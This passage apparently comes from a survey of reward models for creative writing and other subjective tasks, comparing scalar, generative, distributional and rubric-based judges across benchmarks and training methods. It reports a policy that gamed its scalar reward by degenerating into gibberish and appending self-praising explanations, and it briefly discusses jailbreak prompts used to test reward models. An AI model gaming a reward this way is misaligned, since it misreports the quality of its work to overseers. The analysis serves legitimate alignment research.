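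Other writing data don't support the large lead in WritingPreferenceBench. In *EnGRICH*, a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 65.1% on the LitBench pairs and 58.9% on WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, scored 69.8% and 59.1%. Gemma-3-12B, which wasn't trained as a judge, also did slightly better than RM-R1 on both. These figures don't cover the 7-billion-parameter version that reached 81.8%, so that result still lacks an independent check.

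Human critiques did help on WQ-Arena. Gemma-3-12B scored 61.9% after GRPO training that rewarded only correct verdicts, and 65.2% with EnGRICH's full method, which also rewards critiques that include the points people would make.

Even a model that predicts Reddit votes well may predict other readers' preferences poorly. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best scalar model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story in each set. People who read both preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The readers may have disagreed with one another, or the model may have learned to tell better human-written stories from worse ones but not to do the same for GPT's stories.

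### Why the rankings differ

WritingPreferenceBench and RMGAP contradict each other less than their headline results suggest, because neither compares the strongest generative reward models with the strongest scalar ones. WritingPreferenceBench includes the generative model RM-R1 but no scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. RMGAP includes Skywork-Reward-V2 but no generative model trained to judge. The choice of models therefore favors generative models in WritingPreferenceBench and scalar models in RMGAP, regardless of the preferences being tested.

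The benchmarks also measure different abilities. In WritingPreferenceBench, a model's scores have to match the annotators' idea of good writing, which the request doesn't state. In RMGAP, the model has to infer from the request which style would suit. RM-Mistral-7B was the best scalar model on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, but it scored 50.01% on RMGAP. One would expect this result from a model that applies some general preferences about writing and ignores the request, although a faulty run could also produce it.

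The source of the labels probably matters too. People supplied the labels in WritingPreferenceBench, while language models supplied them in RMGAP and Long-form RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 53.1% of English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench and 63.5% of writing pairs in RMGAP. In Long-form RewardBench, a slightly later version picked the best of four writing answers 73.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model's preferences may be easier for reward models to predict.

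Rankings can change even among scalar models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on the answers they disagreed about most, with Claude Sonnet 4 as referee. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had done no better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, came first and agreed with the referee 91.6% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, second among the scalar models on RMGAP, came last with 24.9%. These percentages apply only to pairs chosen for extreme disagreement, so they don't measure ordinary accuracy, but the changes in ranking are a good reason not to choose a reward model from a single leaderboard.

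The three benchmarks support some narrower conclusions. High scores on general tests don't mean a model can judge taste. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B performed close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench, though its later version scored 93.1 on RewardBench. Scalar models can follow a preference stated in the request, but far from reliably. Prompted judges lose much of their accuracy when they score each answer separately with a whole number, so a developer would do better to have the judge compare answers directly or to read a probability from it. None of the benchmarks shows that writing a judgment first is what makes a model good at judging taste. Trained on the same stories, a scalar model and a generative model that wrote no reasons did equally well.

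## Infinity-Chat: queries on which people disagree

WritingPreferenceBench dropped many of the pairs its annotators disagreed on, and RMGAP uses requests that determine which answer is right. Neither covers requests like the original retirement card, for which one office would choose A and another B. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied such queries by asking 25 people about each answer, compared with about three in a typical preference dataset.

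Infinity-Chat has 26,070 open-ended queries that people had typed into a chatbot. GPT-4o selected them from a larger set of short English queries, and 58% of them ask for creative content. The researchers took 50 queries with 15 answers each, and 25 people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall quality. People also compared 10 pairs of answers per query, giving each pair 25 labels on a five-point scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The scores and comparisons total 31,250 labels.

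Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over the five options. All of the raters had English as their first language, and about 85% came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so a more varied sample might well have disagreed more.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended queries. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the published evidence doesn't establish this. Their criticisms don't concern the human ratings.

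### Matching the average rating

Jiang and colleagues compared the average of each answer's 25 human ratings with scores from six scalar reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. They also tested two language-model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions. Over all 750 answers, the correlation with the human average was 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges.

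Correlations varied a lot between individual models. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Tülu 3 project reached 0.46, GPT-4o reached 0.43 when asked about overall quality, and a 70-billion-parameter scalar model from Nvidia reached only 0.08. The predictability of an answer's text to an ordinary language model is a much cruder measure, but its correlation averaged 0.36 across 56 models, slightly better than the typical reward model or judge.

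The researchers then ranked the answers by how widely their ratings were spread. The reward models' correlation fell to 0.18 on the 60 most disputed answers, and the judges' fell to 0.28. Both were close to zero on the 30 most disputed. The pairwise results also fell on the most disputed 65% of pairs, from 0.40 to 0.17 for the Tülu model and from 0.24 to 0.03 for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match people less well where people disagree.

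Any imperfect judge would show some of this drop, because answers chosen for their widely spread ratings have similar averages (ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3), which leaves little variation for a score to predict. With only 30 answers, chance alone can also shift a correlation by about 0.2. The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. With a measure based on the split between majority and minority ratings, the reward models' correlation on the 30 most disputed answers was 0.38, higher than on the full set. The evidence is therefore stronger for the low correlations overall than for the effect of disagreement.

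Even a score that matched the average perfectly would miss how much people disagree. If everyone in the office gives one card a 3, and half give another card a 1 while the other half give it a 5, both cards average 3. A scalar score can't distinguish the two cards, and neither can a judge that writes one grade for each.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, which raise a further problem because a rater's choice can depend on things missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this "hidden context". It proves that when the data cover every pair of answers equally, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. This is because each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins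 at the best fit, the same property that gave the three-rater cycle its equal scores.

Suppose 70% of an office loves the funny card B, and the other 30% can't stand it because the joke is about age. The first two rows of the table show how much each group likes each card, out of 10. The raters only choose between cards, so the reward model isn't trained on these numbers.

| | A (warm) | B (funny) | C (generic) |
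|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 70% | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Minority, 30% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Average liking | 7.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Wins against the other two cards | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.66 | 1.82 | 0 |

The reward model puts B first, although A has the higher average and nobody dislikes it. If the minority had given B a 4 instead of a 0, B's average would be 7.5, the highest. But every rater would make the same choices as before, because 4 is still below the minority's 5 for C, so the reward model's scores would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are.

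As in Xing's example, the model can also rank the majority's favorite second. If the first group made up 60% of the office, A would have 1.4 wins and B 1.2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known defects of the Borda count. The result also depends on C, which hardly anyone wants. Removing C from the data would put B first again.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, so most users have a little less to read, but a few miss information they need to afford college.

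Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, because the learned order then matches the order of the averages. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be useful, since a system that followed the most extreme raters could be dangerous. Hidden context causes problems when some answers, such as B, divide people much more than others do.

Optimization can then turn a small lead into a large one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard formula for the best policy when training penalizes drift from a reference model:

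$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the gap of 0.16 between their scores makes the trained policy write B about five times as often as A. Without the penalty, it would write B every time.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the scalar model's basic design. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

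$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Both train on ordinary preference pairs.

For the 70–30 office, suitable means are 0.05 for A, 0.55 for B and 0 for C, with a standard deviation of 1 for B and 0.01 for the others. The formula predicts that 69% of raters prefer B to A, 71% prefer B to C, and almost everyone prefers A to C. The true shares are 70%, 70% and 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts only 54% for B over A. The large standard deviation also shows that B is the card people disagree about.

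A developer can use this information to rank answers by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. At the 1st percentile, A scores about 0.03 and B about −1.78, so A comes first. But C also beats B, at about −0.02, so a rule this cautious would rank a generic card above one that 70% of the office likes best.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the answers explained. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

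They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The distributional models did worse when ranking answers by mean score, at 31% and 32%, but better when using the 1st percentile, at 20% and 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the ordinary model's. Caution is clearly right for jailbreaks, but the example with card C suggests that it could make a poem blander.

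A spread of scores doesn't show who likes an answer. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise labels aren't enough to identify the groups in a mixed population. If raters split 50–50 on every pair of three answers, they might form two equal groups with opposite rankings, or all six possible rankings might be equally common. Rankings of three or more answers can distinguish these cases. Recording who gave each label would also help, since several choices by one person amount to a partial ranking.

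### Telling a judge whose preference to apply

A description of the person asking gives a reward model context that would otherwise be hidden. A generative model can use the description to write criteria that suit the person, then judge the answers by those criteria. For the minority in the office, it might write "no jokes about age" and give that criterion a high weight. A scalar model can use the description too, as the RMGAP results suggest, but the generative model's criteria let a developer check whether it has interpreted the description correctly.

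Without such a description, a model that writes judgments may apply its own taste to everyone. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two messages to a friend who has lost his job. It prefers the upbeat one as more likely to lift his spirits, while a human critic faults the same message for dismissing his feelings. Friends differ in whether they want cheering up, and neither critique addresses what this one would want. Wang and colleagues reward judges for making the same main points as human critics. This should bring a judge's criteria closer to the critics', but the judge would still apply the same criteria to every user.

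Personalized generative reward models are meant to infer the criteria from a user's past choices. One of them, P-GenRM, derives a persona and a scoring rubric from the user's preference signals and also uses prototypes of users. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to the shopping assistant on Alibaba's Taobao app.

E-GenRM reads the user's request and a record of earlier behavior, such as searches and product comparisons, which a language model has rewritten as a conversation. It then writes weighted criteria, scores two possible replies on each, and chooses the reply with the higher weighted total.

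The training labels come largely from what users did next. At the last step of a shopping task, for example, the product the user bought counts as better than a similar one they considered. Each label records one person's choice, so a majority can't outvote a minority. It still records taste imperfectly, since people also buy things because of delivery times or discounts.

E-GenRM first learned to imitate evaluations by GPT-5.6-Sol. GRPO then rewarded it for choosing the right reply and for making factual claims supported by the available evidence. The last training stage added pairs in which both options met the stated requirements and only personal preference separated them. With these pairs, the 9-billion-parameter version reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 73.7% after further training on ordinary pairs. Its criteria also shared fewer words with GPT-5.6-Sol's, which suggests that the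 gain didn't come from copying them more closely.

### E-GenRM's results and the 14-day trial

The benchmark has 373 decisions from 231 users, labeled by shopping experts who could see what each user did afterward. A model had to choose the correct reply in both orders of presentation.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| E-GenRM, 27 billion parameters | 82.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash with one rubric for all decisions | 80.4 |
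| E-GenRM, 9 billion parameters | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 76.9 |
| Bradley–Terry model, 27 billion parameters | 66.2 |

Sun and colleagues' main result is 87.4%, which E-GenRM reached when it could look up product information and reviews. Without lookup, it led the Bradley–Terry model by 16 points. Both started from the same base model and used the same shopping pairs, so the lead looks like strong evidence for written criteria.

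The scalar baseline was weak, though. Skywork-Reward-V2, also a scalar model, beat it by almost 11 points with less than a third of the parameters and no training on these pairs. A few thousand shopping pairs were probably too few to train a good scalar model, whereas E-GenRM also learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's evaluations. The 9-billion-parameter E-GenRM was only two points ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2, about the size of the sampling error. On the 55 decisions classed as hard, Skywork-Reward-V2 got one more right than the larger E-GenRM. Training Skywork-Reward-V2 further on the shopping data would make the comparison fairer.

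Sun and colleagues also used E-GenRM to train a shopping agent with GRPO and compared it with an agent trained against Gemini-3.8-Flash, which they had calibrated to expert judgments. A separate evaluation model scored the E-GenRM agent 0.728 overall and the Gemini-trained agent 0.715. On fit with personal preferences, the scores were 0.529 and 0.528, up from 0.486 before training. Personalizing the reward model therefore made almost no difference to how well the agent matched individual users. Most of the E-GenRM agent's advantage came from product suitability and general response quality. With DPO, the gap on personal preferences was slightly larger, at 0.505 against 0.493.

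In a 14-day trial on Taobao, the agent trained with E-GenRM raised the share of satisfied users by 2.33 percentage points over a control (p = 0.008). The share of conversations that gave effective help rose by 1.39 points (p = 0.043). The gains are modest, but they were measured on real users, which is rare in research on reward models. The slowest replies also became about 18% faster, which may explain some of the added satisfaction. The published results don't include how the control agent was trained, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from personalized criteria and how much from extra training in general.

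## Ranking-based rewards: using a generative model in reinforcement learning

A better reward model doesn't always train a better policy. E-GenRM's personalized criteria barely changed how well the shopping agent fitted individual users, and *RRC* reports a similar result on general queries. Its generative reward model ranked answers clearly better than a scalar one trained on the same preference labels, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two models supplied the rewards for GRPO. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the generative model won 31.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the one trained with the scalar model won 30.5%. That difference is smaller than the sampling error for the benchmark's 805 prompts.

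Both models were trained on HelpSteer3, but only the generative model learned from the dataset's human-written explanations of the preferences. Some of its lead on answer pairs may come from this extra information, but that doesn't explain why the lead nearly vanished in training.

### Why a verdict's probability makes a poor reward

The usual way to turn a pairwise judge's outputs into rewards for GRPO resembles GRAM's scoring. The judge compares each sampled answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token that marks the sampled answer as better. The policy generates the reference answer by always choosing its most likely next token.

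Written reasoning undermines this conversion. Once the judge has written that card A is personal and the reference would suit anyone, the probability of the matching token is close to 1. *RRC* measured the effect in a generative model that judged answers separately. After written reasoning, 46.0% of its probabilities were above 0.9 and 42.3% were below 0.1, leaving only 11.7% in between.

GRPO then magnifies the remaining differences, as it does with card scores a tenth of a point apart. Probabilities of 0.998, 0.996 and 0.994 would affect the policy as much as scores of 8, 6 and 4.

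Even a well-spread probability can measure the judge's confidence that one card is better, rather than how much better it is. For example, a judge may assign a probability near 1 that a card with a stray comma is worse than the same card without it, although the difference in quality is tiny.

Omitting the judge's reasoning should spread out its probabilities, but also removes any benefit from the reasoning. With 8-billion-parameter judges, policies trained without the reasoning had a win rate of 35.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8% with it.

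### Counting wins instead

*RRC* uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

$$r(o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

The indicator is 1 if answer i beats answer j and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.1. If A beats both other cards and B beats C, the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. *SERL* (2025) had already used an answer's win rate within its group as the reward, with the policy acting as its own judge.

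Win counts from a consistent ranking reflect only the order of the answers, although the researchers want reward gaps to reflect gaps in quality and argue that win counts achieve this. Eight ranked answers always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, so their advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps. Eight nearly identical cards therefore get the same set of advantages as eight that range from excellent to dreadful. Win counts do keep one extreme score from dominating the group, and a consistent ranking always gives every group a training signal.

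GRPO should cancel the scaling factor α, yet performance declined once α exceeded 1. The format reward is a likely reason. When the policy reasoned before answering, it also received 1 point for using the required format. The best of eight answers receives 0.7 points for its wins when α is 0.1 and 70 when α is 10, so the format point has little effect at the higher setting.

The researchers also tested a version that judges each pair eight times and takes the majority verdict. If the majorities form a cycle, they apply the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. With w_ji for the number of votes that prefer j to i, the rule minimizes

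$$\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} w_{ji}$$

Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. C, A, B contradicts 10, and the other four orders contradict at least 12. The rule therefore picks A, B, C and overrides the narrowest majority, which preferred C to A. In practice, the program uses a faster approximation that fixes the order of the most lopsided pair first, then the next most lopsided, and ignores any verdict that would complete a cycle.

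Another version compares each of the policy's answers with anchors, which are answers that a fixed reference policy wrote in advance. The reward is α times the number of anchors beaten. This can show uneven gaps in quality. For example, answer A might beat all eight anchors, B seven and C only one. It can also produce ties.

### The three cards in a perfect cycle

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each card wins once and gets a reward of 0.1. Converting the judge's three verdicts into rewards discards this cycle, and the group gives GRPO no training signal, as with the equal Bradley–Terry scores.

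The Kemeny rule doesn't recover the pattern. The orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B contradict equally many votes, so the program's choice depends on which pair it processes first. It then assigns advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for an order that the votes don't support. These advantages are noise within any one group, though they should mostly average out over many groups.

Win counts can respond to a cycle when the cards aren't equally common. Suppose a group of eight contains six warm cards like A, one B and one C. C beats all six warm cards and gets 6 wins, while the warm cards average 3.5 and B gets 1. Training therefore makes C more likely, which is the right response to a policy that nearly always writes A. As C becomes common, B starts to win, and the policy can keep moving around the cycle instead of settling on an equal mixture. With fixed anchors, the rewards don't respond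 at all, because each card's expected reward doesn't depend on what the policy currently writes.

### What the change achieved

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and, in the anchor version, eight anchors. GPT-5 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard v2. The table shows results for policies that reasoned before answering and were trained against reward models with 8 billion parameters.

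| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

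The main reported gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard. The 8.0% baseline used a judge that didn't write reasoning, so it isn't the same model as the 35.8% baseline. Most of the improvement came from counting wins, and voting added 0.2 to 2 points on these benchmarks.

The Arena-Hard gain is weak evidence by itself, since it amounts to 16 of 500 prompts. But the ranking methods also did better with smaller reward models and with a Qwen policy. Their largest gain was on WildBench, which scores each answer separately, so the gains aren't just a result of training and testing on the same kind of pairwise comparison.

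Ranking also uses more judge calls than the probability method, so *RRC* tested the probability method with extra calls. With 3-billion-parameter judges, a majority vote over repeated judgments reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval, and averaging their probabilities reached 30.1%. Ranking by wins within the group reached 36.4% with a similar number of calls, so more computation alone evidently wasn't enough to match it. However, the description of the test doesn't mention extra opponents for the baseline, so some of the gain may come from comparing each answer with seven or eight others instead of one. Averaging probabilities over the same opponents would separate the effect of ranking from the effect of more opponents.

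The published account of cost correctly gives the number of comparisons within a group of m answers as m(m − 1)/2, but wrongly equates this with growth in proportion to m log m. The number grows with the square of m. A sorting algorithm could order the answers in about m log m comparisons, but it would have to assume that the judge's preferences are transitive.

Anchors also don't save calls in the main experiments. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 calls, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64. For a group of m answers, anchors save calls only when there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 of them, so at most three for a group of eight. In a larger group of 64 answers, eight anchors reduce the number of calls from 2,016 to 512.

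This makes the training times hard to interpret. The anchor version finished sooner despite making more than twice as many comparisons, and eight votes per comparison added only one or two hours. The researchers ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with the policy's training, which can keep much of the judging from adding to the total time. Writing the anchors in advance doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, because the policy's answers are new at every step.

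### Writing-Zero: a random opponent from the same group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, used far fewer comparisons to train a policy on Chinese creative writing. Its judge writes criteria for the request, critiques two answers and scores both. For each request, the training program picks one of the policy's answers at random as the reference and compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, and the program uses this number directly as the answer's advantage.

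If the judge ranks the cards A, B, C and the program draws B, then A gets +1 and C gets −1. If it draws A, both B and C get −1. A single draw is crude, but the average over draws is informative. Without ties, an answer with w wins against the other m − 1 answers has an average advantage, when it isn't the reference itself, of

$$\frac{2w}{m-1} - 1$$

For the three cards, this gives +1, 0 and −1. The method therefore estimates the full win count with one comparison per answer, but the estimate is noisier. In the perfect cycle, every card averages zero, although any single draw favors one card over another.

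An unusually strong or weak reference gives nearly every answer the same reward, so the program discards very one-sided groups. It discards a group of 16 answers if at least 13 receive the same sign. If the judge's ranking were perfectly consistent and the reference counted as −1, the program would discard the group for 7 of the 16 possible references. The policy would learn nothing from those answers, and generating them would use up some of the computation saved on comparisons.

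Jia and colleagues chose references from the current group because a fixed reference soon becomes too weak as the policy improves. *RRC* uses fixed anchors instead, because an unchanged answer can lose reward if its opponents improve along with the policy. Both concerns are reasonable. Fixed anchors give a steadier comparison early on, but once every answer beats all of them, the rewards tie and the signal disappears.

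The generative judge was less accurate than the scalar model on two in-house tests of writing preferences, scoring 57.5% and 54.8% against the scalar model's 64.7% and 62.8%. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 pairs and the judge on about 10,000. The researchers also had to stop training the judge early because more than 95% of its training prompts had become useless, with its sampled verdicts on each prompt either all right or all wrong.

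Although the generative judge was less accurate than the scalar model, it trained a better writing policy. When training started from a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the policy trained with the generative judge scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, against 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model. The scalar-trained policy had degenerated into gibberish. It also appended long explanations of how well it had met the request, averaging 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the other policy. It still scored higher on the public WritingBench, 8.87 to 8.29, which suggests that the benchmark favored the same faulty writing as the scalar model.

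The comparison changes both the judge and how advantages are computed, so it can't show which change prevented the collapse. The in-house scores come from another scalar model, trained on human preferences for that test. The advantage in the human evaluation is more modest. When both versions started from a model that had already learned to write from examples, people preferred the generative-trained version in 28 cases and the scalar-trained one in 18, with 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance.

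Even with a good method of turning pairwise verdicts into scores, a judge still needs good reasons for its verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two pairwise judges, one that had learned from human critiques and one that had learned only from correct verdicts. They scored both judges' verdicts with the same double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after its second loss. The policy trained with the critique-trained judge gave shorter answers and did better on Arena-Hard v2, by an average of 12.92 percentage points across four evaluators.

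### IRPM: a written score for each answer

Another way to avoid pairwise comparisons during policy training is to use pairs only to train the judge. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model that, like J1's pointwise version, learns from preference pairs but scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10.

For each pair, the judge critiques and scores each answer four times. Suppose it gives the preferred card A scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6, and the rejected card C scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5. A's first three scores earn +1 because they exceed C's mean of 6, and its last score earns −1 because it doesn't. C's scores of 6, 6 and 5 earn +1 because they are below A's mean of 7, and its 7 earns −1. GRPO then normalizes the rewards separately for each card and updates the judge. When the human label is "much better", the scores have to differ by an extra point.

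Song and colleagues also tried rewarding judgments in proportion to how strongly they separated the two answers. The scores drifted toward the extremes and training collapsed. A plain reward for scoring an answer on the correct side of the other answer's mean score worked better.

Among reward models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base and trained on the same 21,000 pairs, the scalar model averaged 71.6% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise generative judge 77.7%. IRPM therefore lost little accuracy by scoring answers separately. On the Chatbot Arena votes that had also been difficult for J1, it scored 64.3%, or 66.1% when it averaged eight judgments. The 27-billion-parameter scalar model from the earlier comparison with J1 still led with 68.3%, though it was trained on more data.

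Ties remained a problem, at 11.3% of pairs on those votes. Averaging eight judgments cut this to 0.9% but takes eight times as many calls. Like other pointwise scores, IRPM's can't represent cyclic preferences.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ greatly in how many judgments they need for one prompt, before any voting:

| Method | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One random reference (Writing-Zero) | 7 | 15 |
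| One score per answer (IRPM) | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs (*RRC*) | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors (*RRC*) | 64 | 128 |

A pairwise reward model also has to process two answers instead of one, which matters for long stories, although generating the critique often takes longer than processing the answers.

Song and colleagues report that IRPM used a quarter as many judge calls as Reward Reasoning Model, a pairwise judge. They had the pairwise judge compare each of eight answers with four opponents, which took 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. IRPM needed only eight calls, but Writing-Zero's method would have needed seven.

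Their time measurements are more useful because they include training the reward model. All three reward models in the table had 32 billion parameters and ran on the same hardware.

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Seconds of judging per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 | 108 | 560 |

The scalar model needed 59 hours in total, IRPM 129 and RM-R1 168. A developer who reuses the reward model needs the hours in the first column only once. Training each further policy takes about a quarter longer with IRPM than with the scalar model, and nearly three times as long with RM-R1.

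Whether IRPM's extra computation leads to better answers to open-ended queries remains untested. Song and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which have checkable answers. IRPM raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than a scalar model produced. With four votes per answer, IRPM raised accuracy to 56.6% and also outperformed RM-R1.

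### What developers say they use

Technical reports from Nvidia and DeepSeek describe using generative reward models to train released models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia first used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as a judge. The judge writes a comparison of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). During training, its reward was lower the further these numbers were from the human labels.

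The policy generates 16 answers per prompt. Nvidia arranges them in a ring and compares each answer only with its two neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. Each answer appears once first and once second, which offsets position bias. But neighbors are assigned by chance, and a weak neighbor may make an answer look better.

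If two answers get equal helpfulness scores, the ranking s breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 − s points and the second loses the same amount. For example, if the judge gives both answers a 4 and the pair a ranking of 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. The rule always separates tied answers, but it can put them further apart than answers with different scores. Here the gap is three points, whereas answers scored 4 and 3 are only one point apart.

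Nvidia also found that the policy's reasoning grew rapidly during training, although the judge saw only the final answer. The team added rewards for brevity relative to the rest of the group, and bonuses for the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer if their quality was in the top fifth. This cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy. These terms can separate the longest and shortest responses in a group by up to two points, on top of the judge's scores, so length could decide the reward when responses are of similar quality.

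*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the same kind of judge and the same length controls but compares all pairs of answers to each prompt to get a better training signal. Neither report compares the ring with all pairs, or a generative judge with a scalar one, in otherwise identical policy training. The reports therefore don't show how much the extra computation improved quality, only that Nvidia considered it worthwhile.

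*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging and answering together. DeepSeek trains specialist models for different domains in this way, then distills more than ten of them into the final model.

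According to DeepSeek, using one network as both policy and judge gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The report includes no experiment that isolates either benefit, and it doesn't specify whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them. Sharing the network is also risky because a policy biased toward polish in its writing may have the same bias in its judgments, and training will correct this only if the rubrics or the human annotations penalize it.

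## Rubric-ARM and related models: writing the grading criteria first

Whether a rubric penalizes polished but empty answers depends on who writes it and what they know about the answers. The term comes from education, where a rubric lists what an examiner should look for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. For the retirement card, an analytic rubric could include a five-point scale for warmth, and an atomic rubric could include the question "Does it have four lines?"

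*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) was an early paper to use such lists for reinforcement learning on tasks without a mechanical check. A judge reads the query, the rubric and one answer, then returns a reward between 0 and 1. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites its relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The baselines were judges that gave each answer one overall grade. Training changed only the policy, so it couldn't improve a poor rubric.

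RM-R1 writes its criteria as part of each judgment. Rubric-ARM uses a separate model to write the rubric, and training improves both that model and the one that applies it (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

### Training the rubric generator and the judge

The rubric generator reads only the query x and writes a rubric r. The judge reads the query, the rubric and two answers, explains how the answers do on each criterion, and names the winner o. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and first imitate existing examples of rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning then uses preference pairs, with o* as the label for the preferred answer:

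$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,o^*)}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,r)} \big[\mathbf{1}[o = o^*]\big]$$

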